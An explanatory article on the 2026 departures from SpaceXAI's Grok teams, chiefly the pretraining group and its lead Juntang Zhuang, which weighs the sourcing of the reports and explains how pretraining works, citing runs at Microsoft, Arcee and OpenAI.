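# The loss of SpaceXAI's pretraining team and the departure of Juntang Zhuang

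## SpaceXAI and the stages of building a Grok model

In May 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left Elon Musk's AI lab since SpaceX bought it in February. The lab's core pretraining team handles the first and usually largest stage of building Grok models. It was reportedly down to a handful of people after its lead, Juntang Zhuang, left.

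### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the lab as xAI in March 2023 with 11 co-founders. Between them they had worked at Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model during training. Grok is both the lab's family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. The first version came out in November 2023. In March 2025 xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk already owned.

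In January 2026, Grok's website drew about 3.4% of traffic to generative AI chatbots, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini, according to Similarweb figures that Babu and Hu cited for Reuters.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that June. SpaceX paid in its own shares. Investors got 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some executives could take cash instead, according to an unnamed person in Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*.

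The price is less certain. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the deal who put xAI's value at $250 billion and SpaceX's at $1 trillion, and Dawn's source gave the same numbers. SpaceX's accounts treat the deal as one between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both, so two of his companies set the $250 billion figure between themselves. It is, however, close to the roughly $230 billion valuation at which Tesla, another Musk company, had invested in xAI in January.

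Musk said he made the purchase to build data centres in orbit (Fortune, 2026). Sceptics thought the motive was that the merger gave xAI a way to pay for chips, electricity and buildings, as *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported soon after the deal. Their view had some support, since the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

Renaming xAI took longer than acquiring it. On 6 May 2026 Musk posted that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). A statement on xAI's website that day already used the new name, but SpaceX's June prospectus still used "xAI", and xAI did not rebrand publicly until July.

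On 4 October, Musk agreed to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI after President Donald Trump began pressing for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company's X account switched to the new name six days later. The departures are still best known under the name SpaceXAI because The Information headlined its story "The SpaceXAI Exodus".

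### The February reorganisation and the co-founders' exits

On 11 February, nine days after the purchase, Musk told xAI's staff that the company would work in four groups. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) gave the four as Grok's chatbot and voice product, Coding, Imagine and Macrohard, and Babu and Hu reported who would run them:

- **Grok and voice:** Aman Madaan, who took on Grok's main model as well as its speech features.
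- **Coding:** Manuel Kroiss, a co-founder, who also took machine-learning infrastructure, the systems on which the lab trains and runs its models.
- **Imagine:** Guodong Zhang, another co-founder, in charge of the system that generates images and video.
- **Macrohard:** Toby Pohlen, also a co-founder. The name is a play on Microsoft, and the aim was a software company that AI agents would run.

Musk attributed the reorganization partly to the company's size. He wrote in posts quoted in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus* (Oreskovic, 2026) that it would "improve speed of execution" and had "required parting ways with some people". At the staff meeting, he added that some people suit a company's early stages better than its later ones. So the company chose at least some of the February exits.

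This plan had no separate pretraining group. Pretraining probably fell under Grok's main model, the infrastructure work that Kroiss headed, or both, but that is a guess based on the job descriptions.

Three of the four group heads had left by the end of March, and by early May a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, was in charge of the whole unit, according to *SpaceX and xAI*, Wayt's (2026) organisation chart for The Information.

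Those three exits belong to a longer run. All 11 co-founders left within about two years:

- Kyle Kosic: mid-2024, for OpenAI
- Christian Szegedy: February 2025
- Igor Babuschkin: August 2025, to start a venture capital firm
- Greg Yang: 20 January 2026, after a diagnosis of Lyme disease
- Tony Wu: 9 February 2026
- Jimmy Ba: 10 February 2026
- Toby Pohlen: 26 February 2026
- Zihang Dai: by mid-March 2026
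- Guodong Zhang: 12 March 2026
- Manuel Kroiss: reported on 25 March 2026
- Ross Nordeen: 27 March 2026

The dates for Yang, Wu, Ba and Zhang are the most reliable because they announced their own exits, although The Next Web puts Wu's a day later than Nolan does. Bloomberg covered two of these announcements as they happened, in *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) and *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Pohlen's exact day comes from a minor website, AI Directory (2026). The last two exits come from Business Insider's reporting, as relayed by other outlets, including AI News in *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026). Kroiss, whom The Next Web describes as the leader of the pretraining team, had told people he was leaving, and the date above is the day Business Insider reported it.

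Press counts of the co-founders differ because some outlets include Musk and start from 12, while others leave him out and start from 11.

Four of the 11 co-founders had left before SpaceX bought the company, and the other seven left in the eight weeks after. The Information's figure of more than 50 departures excludes the co-founders, so the lab lost its founding scientists and many of the people who worked under them in the same few months.

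### How a model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and engineers measure both a model's input and its training data in tokens. Models that handle pictures cut images into tokens too. The function's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Grok-1, the lab's first model, has 314 billion parameters.

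Making such a model takes four steps, and each one works on what the step before hands over.

**Data.** Engineers gather text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. They remove junk and duplicates, decide how much of each kind to keep, and cut the result into tokens. This produces an ordered store of tokens, which runs to trillions for a large current model. Ownership of X helps with gathering text, and SpaceX's prospectus describes the network as a "data engine" for its AI business. Other companies' models are another source. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Musk testified in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok.

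**Pretraining.** The parameters start out as random numbers, and the model's first predictions are worthless. Training shows it a passage, compares its prediction with the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, which engineers call the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the true next token)

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a 1% chance. The training software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. It repeats this an enormous number of times, on many thousands of chips at once.

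Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next in it. Predicting text well takes more than spelling and grammar. Some knowledge of chemistry or programming helps in predicting the next token in a chemistry textbook or a computer program, and the model's parameters come to hold a good deal of both.

Pretraining produces a set of parameters called the base model, which is capable but awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In March 2024, xAI released the Grok-1 base model for download, with no tuning for conversation.

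**Post-training** turns the base model into one that follows instructions. It usually begins by training the model on good answers to sample requests, written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. For code, the grader can be a program that runs the result and checks that it works. For an essay or advice, it is often a second model trained on human ratings.

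Post-training can take a lot of labour and computing. Until September 2025, xAI's largest division was its data annotators, who prepared and labelled material for training Grok. The company laid off 500 of them that month. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as running at the scale of pretraining. Post-training produces a finished model that can hold a conversation, reason through a problem at length and use tools such as web search.

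**Product.** Engineers then put the model on servers and build services around it. They write the instructions it receives before each conversation, connect it to search and to X, add speech, and set limits on what it may do. One model can be used in many products. Grok runs in its own apps, inside X, in Tesla cars and, through a programming interface, in other companies' software. Users' activity in these products can become data for the next model.

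Post-training can change a model's tone and habits fairly easily, but making up for a poor base model is much harder.

Most basically, the lab fixes a model's size and design, meaning the number of parameters and how they connect, before pretraining starts, and these mostly stay the same in later stages. The model also learns most of its facts during pretraining, from far more text than post-training normally uses, so its knowledge of a subject that the pretraining data barely covered tends to stay limited.

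Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed on its own. If a base model solves a hard problem once in ten tries and training lets it make 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so there is usually a success to strengthen. If a weaker base model solves the same problem once in 10,000 tries, that chance falls to about 0.16%. Nearly all the computing spent on the problem is then wasted, because when every attempt fails equally, there is no better attempt to strengthen.

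Engineers can lessen this problem by starting with easier tasks, giving credit for partial progress, or showing the model solutions from a stronger one. A lab can also skip the stage and build on a base model that somebody else trained. With these remedies, a lab's weak base model need not lead to a weak product, at least for a while. But a lab that builds on another's base model inherits its design and gaps, and a lab can only copy a stronger model's answers if it has access to one.

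Coding and Macrohard, two of the four groups Musk set up in February, depended on this chain just as the Grok chatbot did, because a coding assistant or an office agent is a language model with further training and tools. A fault in the base model would affect all three.

Losing a pretraining team would not affect new releases immediately, because the base model is a file that stays on the company's servers when the people who made it leave. Other teams can keep refining it and releasing new versions for months. Any harm would likely appear first in the next base model, which may be several releases away.

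## What was reported in May 2026 and how well it is supported

Theo Wayt's report appeared in The Information on 14 May 2026, eight days after Musk announced that xAI would become SpaceXAI. Its main claim is that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on the Grok models had left since February. That claim appears in the headline and opening, the only parts outside the paywall. Most people know the other details only from other outlets' summaries.

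*SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* (Ashraf, 2026), one of those summaries, appeared on Stocktwits, a social network for investors, on the day the article came out. It is the source for the figure of 200 researchers at the lab in late 2025 and for the exits of the coding, world-model and voice leaders. The claim about pretraining comes from another summary, *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026), which the investors' newsletter Market Briefs published two days later.

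### More than 50 exits

Wayt attributes the figure to "several people with knowledge of the moves". These sources could be managers who handled the dismissals, colleagues who stayed, or some of the people who left. No full list of names has appeared, so outsiders cannot check the total person by person.

The count covers researchers and engineers who worked on Grok and left in the 101 days between the purchase and the article. It excludes the co-founders, seven of whom left in the same period, so the lab lost at least 58 technical people. It presumably also excludes managers such as Anthony Armstrong, xAI's chief financial officer, whose April exit is shown in the organisation chart The Information updated on 7 May. The "more than 50" in that chart refers to the executives shown, not to departures.

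Other outlets had counted far fewer exits earlier in the year:

- In February, Nolan found public posts from at least six departing researchers, besides two co-founders.
- The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* put the number of engineers who had announced exits within about a week that month at 10 or more.
- In mid-March, Fortune wrote of about a dozen senior engineers.

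These counts probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The largest, a dozen engineers, is about a quarter of Wayt's total. The early counts probably missed many people, since not everyone posts about leaving a job and Fortune's number covered only senior engineers. If those dozen were everyone who had left by mid-March, roughly 40 more people must have left in the next two months.

According to The Deep Dive, some of the engineers who announced their exits in February had left weeks earlier, which would be before SpaceX owned the lab. A count based on announcement dates would wrongly include them. It is not known whether Wayt's count includes them, but the error would probably be a few people at most.

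In early May, The Information had already reported new departures, including staff cuts the previous Friday, in a story about visits to xAI by staff from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The reporters, Wayt, Laura Bratton and Erin Woo, cited two people with direct knowledge of the companies. This is not independent confirmation, because Wayt worked on both stories and may have used some of the same sources. But the outlet has been right about this lab before. In March it reported that the co-founder Guodong Zhang planned to leave, according to Business Today (2026), and Zhang's own announcement confirmed it.

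Wayt wrote that the 50 left through layoffs, firings and voluntary departures. There is good evidence for layoffs, since Musk confirmed some in February. But neither the free part of the article nor the two summaries give the proportions, which would show whether the lab mostly chose to shrink or was failing to keep staff it presumably wanted.

### The team leaders and the pretraining group

According to Ashraf, Wayt reported that the leaders of the teams working on coding, world models and Grok's voice feature had left earlier in May. A world model predicts how a scene or environment will change. These claims are easier to check than a total number of departures, because each concerns a particular job and the person who held it.

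The May departure from the coding group was probably its second change of leader in about two months. Manuel Kroiss, the co-founder in charge of coding, had left by the end of March, so the person who left in May was probably his successor or the head of a smaller team within the group.

The pretraining claim matters most for future Grok models but has the weakest public support. Market Briefs wrote that the team had shrunk to a handful of people and that its lead, Juntang Zhuang, had left. Ashraf's summary does not mention pretraining. Market Briefs credits The Information, but it also draws on another outlet's coverage of the February exits, so it may not have worked from Wayt's full text.

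Three things are missing from the claim as it reached the public.

The first is the team's size before the exits. If "a handful" means five people, a team of 10 would have lost half its members, and a team of 30 would have lost 83%.

It is also unclear who counted as a member. Musk's February plan had no separate pretraining group, and people who prepare training data or run the chips also contribute to pretraining. A count of the core team could leave them out, so the lab might have had five people in "pretraining" and several times that number who had worked on a pretraining run.

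Zhuang's exit alone could not have reduced a sizeable team to a handful, so others must have left the company or moved to different work inside it. Nobody has publicly explained where they went. Transfers would do less harm than departures, because the company could move those people back.

On a personal website, Zhuang claims to have been the pretraining lead for Grok-2 mini, a small model from 2024. That makes Market Briefs' description of Zhuang's role plausible, but it does not establish who ran the whole team in 2026.

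### Why 50 out of 200 is not a quarter

Ashraf wrote that the exits had brought the number of researchers down from 200 in late 2025, but gave no later figure. Dividing 50 by 200 does not give the share of researchers the lab lost, because the two numbers are counts of different things.

The 50 include engineers but the 200 are all researchers, so dividing one by the other overstates the share of researchers who left. However, AI labs use both titles loosely, and an engineer who keeps a training run going may matter as much as a researcher who designs one. The 50 are only about 4% of the whole company, which had more than 1,200 employees in 2025.

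Wayt's figure covers only exits, and the lab was also hiring, so the figure isn't the net change in the lab's size. Business Today reported, for example, that xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor in March. Both had worked in product engineering, so they might not count as researchers, and neither was an obvious replacement for someone who trained base models.

Other adjustments would make the loss larger. "More than 50" is a minimum, and it excludes the co-founders, although the 200 may include those who were still at the lab in late 2025.

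Every case in the table starts with 200 researchers and rounds the number of departures to 50. The split between researchers and engineers and the number of new hires are invented to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumption | Researchers remaining | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 50 were researchers, and the lab hired none | 150 | −25% |
| 30 were researchers, and the lab hired none | 170 | −15% |
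| 30 were researchers, and the lab hired 20 new ones | 190 | −5% |
| All 50 were researchers, seven co-founders also left, and the lab hired none | 143 | −28.5% |

The starting date is uncertain too. The figure of 200 dates from late 2025, while the 50 covers the period from 2 February. The 50 could therefore include people who joined after late 2025, and may leave out some of the 200 who left before 2 February.

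None of these percentages would show much about pretraining, because a lab that lost 5% of its researchers could have lost almost its entire pretraining team if that team was small.

### What SpaceX and Musk have said

Neither SpaceX nor Musk appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the figure of 50 or the claim about pretraining. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt, according to Fortune. That fits with heavy turnover, but he wrote it two months before Wayt's article.

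The closest thing to a company statement on staffing after the article came out is in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated 1 June that SpaceX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Such a document must describe the main risks to the business, and investors can sue if it misleads them on something important.

SpaceX told investors that it was still integrating its "recently formed" AI business, and that it had made and was continuing to make "changes in personnel", reorganisations and acquisitions. It listed "loss of knowledge" among the risks of one company absorbing another. In a separate warning about acquisitions, which named the xAI deal, it mentioned the difficulty of keeping key staff.

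In the first of these statements, SpaceX admits that people had come and gone and that more changes were under way. The other two only describe what might happen. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves in court, and many would write much the same after any large purchase. SpaceX also presented the personnel changes as a way to speed up its AI work. The passages support Wayt's general picture of a lab in flux, but they do not give the number of departures or mention pretraining.

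The filing's more distinctive warnings about people concern Musk. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) noted that SpaceX called him the "driving force" behind its growth and had no key-person insurance, which would pay the company if it lost him.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC about SpaceX's IPO filing on 16 June, four days after the company's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group objected in its letter that the filing left out both the co-founders' exits and Musk's post about rebuilding xAI. The group also argued that SpaceX should perhaps have tested whether xAI's assets had lost value (an impairment test). SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and the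 SEC declined to discuss a specific company.

The letter adds little support to Wayt's claims. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, and the exits it cited, those of the co-founders, were already public. Musk's control of both companies also weakens the letter's accounting point, because SpaceX would normally have carried over xAI's assets at their existing book values, leaving no new $250 billion asset to write down.

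Later reporting suggests that the cuts continued. In November 2026, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported, also from unnamed sources, that around 60 people were laid off in one week from Grok Imagine, the image and video product. Those layoffs came six months after Wayt's article and are not part of the 50, but they make a loss of 50 people over three months easier to believe.

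### How "left" became "lost to rivals"

The Information reported in its headline that more than 50 people had left and that Meta and Thinking Machines were hiring staff. Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company led by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. In the article's opening lines, Wayt includes people the company had dismissed in the total and does not claim that all 50 had gone to competitors, though a reader could easily take the headline to mean that.

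Ashraf merged the two facts. The summary opens with the claim that more than 50 people had "left xAI to join other tech firms", and layoffs and firings appear only in the next paragraph. The hires it lists at three named rivals total at least 20, which does not support the opening claim. Some of the others joined different labs or started companies, but the summary does not account for all of them.

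Market Briefs made a different change. It left out the layoffs and firings and wrote that SpaceXAI had watched more than 50 researchers "walk out the door". It mentions engineers in the bullet points at the top, but only researchers in the headline and opening paragraph. Anyone who compares those with the figure of 200 gets the misleading figure of a quarter.

Market Briefs wrote that Zhuang, the pretraining lead, "walked", which suggests a resignation. But it used similar language for all 50 departures, including those of people who had lost their jobs, so its wording is poor evidence that Zhuang chose to leave.

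## What a pretraining team does and how few people can do it

Whether a handful of people is enough depends on what the lab wants from them. xAI published little about how it trained Grok, so the details of the job here come from other labs. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report Microsoft AI published in June 2026, describes a model that Microsoft built from scratch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project by Arcee AI, a start-up that shared the work with two other companies.

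### Collecting and filtering the data

A raw web page is mostly menus, adverts and footers, so the first job is to pull out the text worth training on. Off-the-shelf tools often drop equations and computer code, which are among the things a lab most wants. Microsoft's engineers wrote separate extractors for some important sites and used AI models on others, which could keep or delete text but not add any. For Wikipedia, they trained on the site's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the clean text but gave better results.

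The engineers then remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but they also have to catch pages that differ by a few words, pages that a site generated from one template, and thousands of near-identical student answers to the same programming exercise. A model that trains too often on one passage tends to memorise it, and Microsoft found that repetition hurts larger models more. The engineers also remove published test questions, because training on the answers inflates a model's test scores.

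Someone then has to decide how much of each source to use. Microsoft had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens and trained on 30 trillion. Its engineers used the mathematics text more than five times on average and left much of the general web text unused. Code made up 55% of the training.

If the people who built all this leave, the filters and proportions remain as programs and settings, but new engineers may not know how the parts affect each other. For example, when Microsoft's software finds the same document in two datasets, it keeps only the copy in the higher-ranked one. An engineer who edits one dataset can therefore change the contents of another, and may then misjudge which dataset made the model better or worse.

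### Choosing a design from small test runs

The team also decides the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts", in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Microsoft's model has about a trillion parameters, but each token passes through only 35 billion of them, because the router picks 8 of 512 experts. Those 35 billion, called the active parameters, largely determine how much computing each token takes.

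Nobody can afford to try every design at full size. Researchers train small versions of each candidate, measure the loss, and fit a curve that predicts the loss of a large version. These curves are called scaling laws. DeepMind researchers published the best-known form in 2022:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the small runs.

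The exponents are well below 1, so reducing the loss takes large increases in model size or data. If b is 0.3, halving the data term takes about ten times as much data. The formula also helps a lab avoid spending on the wrong thing, such as a bigger model when most of the avoidable loss comes from having too little text.

Microsoft scored proposed changes with a simpler curve that used total computing in place of N and D. A score of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more computing to reach the same loss as the new one. Across the last four generations of Microsoft's design, the changes multiplied to a score of 1.69, so the earliest of the four would have needed 69% more computing to match the latest.

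Small tests can also mislead. For an earlier model, Microsoft's researchers compared a data mix heavy in code with one heavy in science and mathematics. In small models, the science mix did better on science questions. The researchers then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, for about 20 trillion tokens. Midway through training, the model trained on the code mix overtook the other, and it ended up better at science.

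The researchers suspected two high-quality but repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science mix and 0.3% of the code mix. Small models had gained from these sources, but a large model probably ran out of new things to learn from them. After that, the team checked how each mix performed as models grew instead of trusting its ranking at one size.

When experienced researchers leave, the lab's biggest loss is probably their knowledge of which predictions from small tests failed at full size. A new team can run the same tests and fit the same curves, but it may not know about those failures and would have to pay for large runs to rediscover them.

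### Setting the optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that decides how far to move each parameter after a batch of text. Juntang Zhuang's best-known research paper introduced one called AdaBelief. An optimiser's most important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. If it is too high, the loss can rise sharply and never recover, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing power on tiny improvements.

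Teams change the learning rate during training. Microsoft raised it gradually over the first 12 billion tokens and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. Many teams lower it to a hundredth, but Microsoft's researchers found that stopping at a tenth gave a better model after reinforcement learning, which they might have missed if they had looked only at the pretraining loss.

A small team can repeat an old run by copying all these settings. The settings are less reliable for a new design, because the best values depend on model size and batch size, among other things. Without an optimiser specialist, the lab would probably keep the old values to be safe. That should still produce a usable model, though it may waste some computing, and the lab would have a problem if the run became unstable and nobody knew which setting to change.

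### Spreading the work over thousands of chips

A simple estimate gives the computing that a run needs:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, D is again the number of training tokens, and N here counts only active parameters. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another.

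Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. It needs 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^13, or about 1.2×10^25 operations. Suppose the lab has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would finish in under three days, but no real run gets near full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Compute utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that the run actually uses, and it makes a large difference to the schedule:

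| Compute utilisation | Useful operations per second | Length of the hypothetical run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 2×10^19 | About 7 days |
| 20% | 1×10^19 | About 14 days |
| 10% | 5×10^18 | About 28 days |

A drop in efficiency from 40% to 10% keeps all 50,000 chips occupied for another three weeks, or about 25 million chip-hours. An internal xAI memo in April 2026 included a complaint about this kind of inefficiency.

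Microsoft's figures allow a check of the formula against a real run. With 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3×10^24 operations. Microsoft used 8,192 chips, each rated at 2.5×10^15 operations a second, at about 20% utilisation, so the main run should have taken about 18 days. Microsoft AI reports 51 hours of overhead, a tenth of the total time, which implies about 19 productive days out of 21. The estimate is therefore about a day short.

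By the same formula, the two large comparison runs that led to the lesson about data mixes took about 5.5×10^24 operations in total, nearly 90% as many as the main run of the final model.

Microsoft's 20% also suggests that 40% is ambitious for a mixture-of-experts model, in which chips constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. But labs measure utilisation differently, so percentages from two companies may not be comparable. Microsoft's engineers compared their speed with the chips' 16-bit rating, although they did some of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. They also gave up some speed so that two identical runs would produce exactly the same model, which makes faults easier to trace.

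Getting even to 20% utilisation took more than 20 separate improvements. One routine used only 10% of a chip's memory bandwidth. An engineer replaced it with one that used about 80%, which made training as a whole about 3% faster. Most of the gains were of that size. Microsoft had raised utilisation from 18% to 22%, but it fell to 16% when the company moved to a design with more and smaller experts and doubled the number of chips. The engineers then had to work it back up to 20%.

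So a lab that loses its systems engineers can keep most of its speed as long as it keeps the same model design and chips. If it changes either, its next run may be slow and it may have nobody who can speed it up.

### Watching the run

Once training starts, somebody has to watch it. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs even if nobody takes a holiday. Automatic alarms can let people sleep, but a team of five still has little time to design the next model.

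Much of watching a run is judging whether something odd on a chart matters. In Microsoft's run, the training loss jumped several times early on. Its engineers connected the jumps to code data and to the router sending too many tokens to a few experts. They left the run alone and the loss recovered each time, so stopping might have wasted days.

OpenAI staff described the same problem in a recorded discussion about GPT-4.5, a very large model the company released in February 2025. Alan D. Thompson's timeline of OpenAI's models dates the recording to 11 April 2025. One speaker said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording, also quotes the remark that "you are at times reading tea leaves".

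Arcee's engineers had the opposite experience. Their first few runs of Trinity Large looked healthy, with the loss falling and the work spread fairly evenly among the experts. Then the router began to overload some experts, others stopped being useful, and the model stopped improving. The engineers tried a lower learning rate and two other small changes, each of which helped only for a while.

Short of time, Sirovatka and colleagues made six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts and a switch to more precise arithmetic. The next run worked and finished without any jumps in the loss, but they never had time to test which changes had fixed the problem. One of the six, a penalty on extreme values in the model's output, was off at first because a bug had set its strength to zero. When the team added it partway through, they had to use a hundredth of the planned strength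 to keep the run stable.

A successor who inherited Trinity's settings would know that the six changes work together, but not which are safe to remove. The original engineers might have a good guess.

Hardware fails too. Arcee trained on a new type of Nvidia chip, and faults kept recurring, though updates to the chips' built-in software gradually reduced them. The team kept spare machines ready and set an alarm for whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step. Faults that slow a run without stopping it are harder to spot. In Microsoft's run, they accounted for 18 of the 51 hours of overhead, more than any other cause.

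The hardest faults to diagnose may be those that could come from either the hardware or the software. During the GPT-4.5 run, the software crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that people could easily have ignored it. The team voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple addition routine in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the AI industry uses. According to Deciphr AI, fixing the bug cleared up several problems that had seemed unrelated. Finding it took an engineer who knew OpenAI's code well enough to notice that the run used a part of PyTorch that most people's programs never use.

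### Handing over the base model

A pretraining team usually keeps training the model after the main run ends. Before the reinforcement learning team took over, Microsoft trained its model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science and mathematics, and increased the length of text the model could handle at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000.

The pretraining team also hands over a base model more than once. Microsoft's reinforcement learning team started work on early base models and switched to better ones as they arrived. To avoid starting again each time, it trained the new base model on successful answers from the old one. These handovers require the two teams to work closely for months. When the model keeps failing at something, post-training staff need to ask the pretraining team whether the cause could be a gap in the pretraining data or a mistake in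 post-training. If the pretraining team has gone, they may spend weeks trying to fix a problem that only a new base model can solve.

### How many people other labs use

The largest labs have far more than a handful of people working on pretraining. The pretraining lead for Google's Gemini 3 said that "maybe 150-200 people" worked on it day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and testing, according to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*. Anthropic's head of training, Nick Joseph, managed more than 40 people when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024. That figure is old and may include people who didn't work on pretraining. Microsoft's report gives no headcount.

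Trinity Large is the best evidence on what a smaller group can do. The report lists 66 people: 29 at Arcee, 7 at Prime Intellect (which managed the chips), and 30 at DatologyAI (which prepared all the pretraining data). The pretraining team was smaller, because the list includes people who worked on other stages and presumably some managers. Nobody has said how many people worked on pretraining full time. The group that designed and ran the training may have been no more than 20 people.

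But that group had a lot of help. A company's worth of specialists worked on the data alone, and the engineers adapted free training and optimiser code instead of writing their own. The run was also fairly small. With 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, it took about 1.3×10^24 operations, roughly a ninth as many as the hypothetical run above.

The lowest estimate comes from the OpenAI recording. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with everything OpenAI now knew, and the answer was about five to ten people. This matches the "handful" reportedly left at SpaceXAI, but it was an informal guess about a two-year-old model, and it assumed the team would have OpenAI's existing software and its pick of OpenAI's staff. In the same discussion, Altman said GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Business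 Insider's article about the recording applied the "hundreds" figure to GPT-4, but the quotation in Deciphr AI's summary names GPT-4.5.

Retraining GPT-4 would take ten people, rather than the hundreds who worked on GPT-4.5, mostly because OpenAI had already worked out how to do it. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computing power, and some of its problems were new.

### Repeating a run, finishing one and designing a better model

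A handful of people could plausibly repeat an old Grok run if they had the original data and software and other staff kept the chips working. Repeating a run is harder on new equipment. When Arcee's engineers set up their new chips, early versions of PyTorch did not fully support them and later versions ran slowly, so the team had to search for a release that worked.

Finishing a run that someone else started could be easy or close to impossible, depending on its condition. Microsoft's engineers changed no settings during their main run, and a few people with good alarms might have managed it. OpenAI, by contrast, started training GPT-4.5 with known problems unsolved and kept improving the system as it ran. At one point the status page showed about two years to completion, and only the team's fixes brought that down to something practical. One speaker in *GPT 4.5* said the run was at the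 edge of what staff could keep up with. A handful of newcomers would probably have had to abandon it or accept a much weaker model.

Designing a clearly better model takes the most people. OpenAI began preparing GPT-4.5 about a year before training started and made several very large trial runs. Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose its data mix. A team of five could start that many runs, but it would struggle to study the results while improving the architecture and fixing the training software.

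A large staff does not guarantee good pretraining. According to The Information, Google built Gemini 3 largely through better pretraining at a time when OpenAI had been struggling with it, even though OpenAI had a far bigger staff than SpaceXAI's handful. A few excellent researchers who know what to try may do better than a large team that does not. They can also borrow ideas from other companies' reports, such as Microsoft's and Arcee's, which explain many of the choices in detail.

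If the May report was right about the team's size, SpaceXAI could probably still have made a base model much like its last one. To make a much better one, it would have needed to hire people, move them from other groups or bring in another company's team.

### How much AI coding agents change the numbers

Most of these headcounts date from 2024 and 2025. AI coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the same work would probably need fewer people now. TeamDay reported that the Gemini 3 pretraining lead told interviewers each new generation of models could help the team's research in new ways. No lab seems to have published a measure of how many pretraining staff its agents replace.

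Agents should help most where a computer can check the result. They can rewrite a slow routine, time it, and keep trying until it gets faster. Microsoft's software compares test runs with stored results and flags any difference, however small, so an agent that accidentally changed the arithmetic would find out quickly. Agents could also search for a working version of PyTorch, as Arcee did, look through code for a rare bug, or read the logs overnight. A handful of people with good agents could therefore do much of the engineering that used to take a few dozen.

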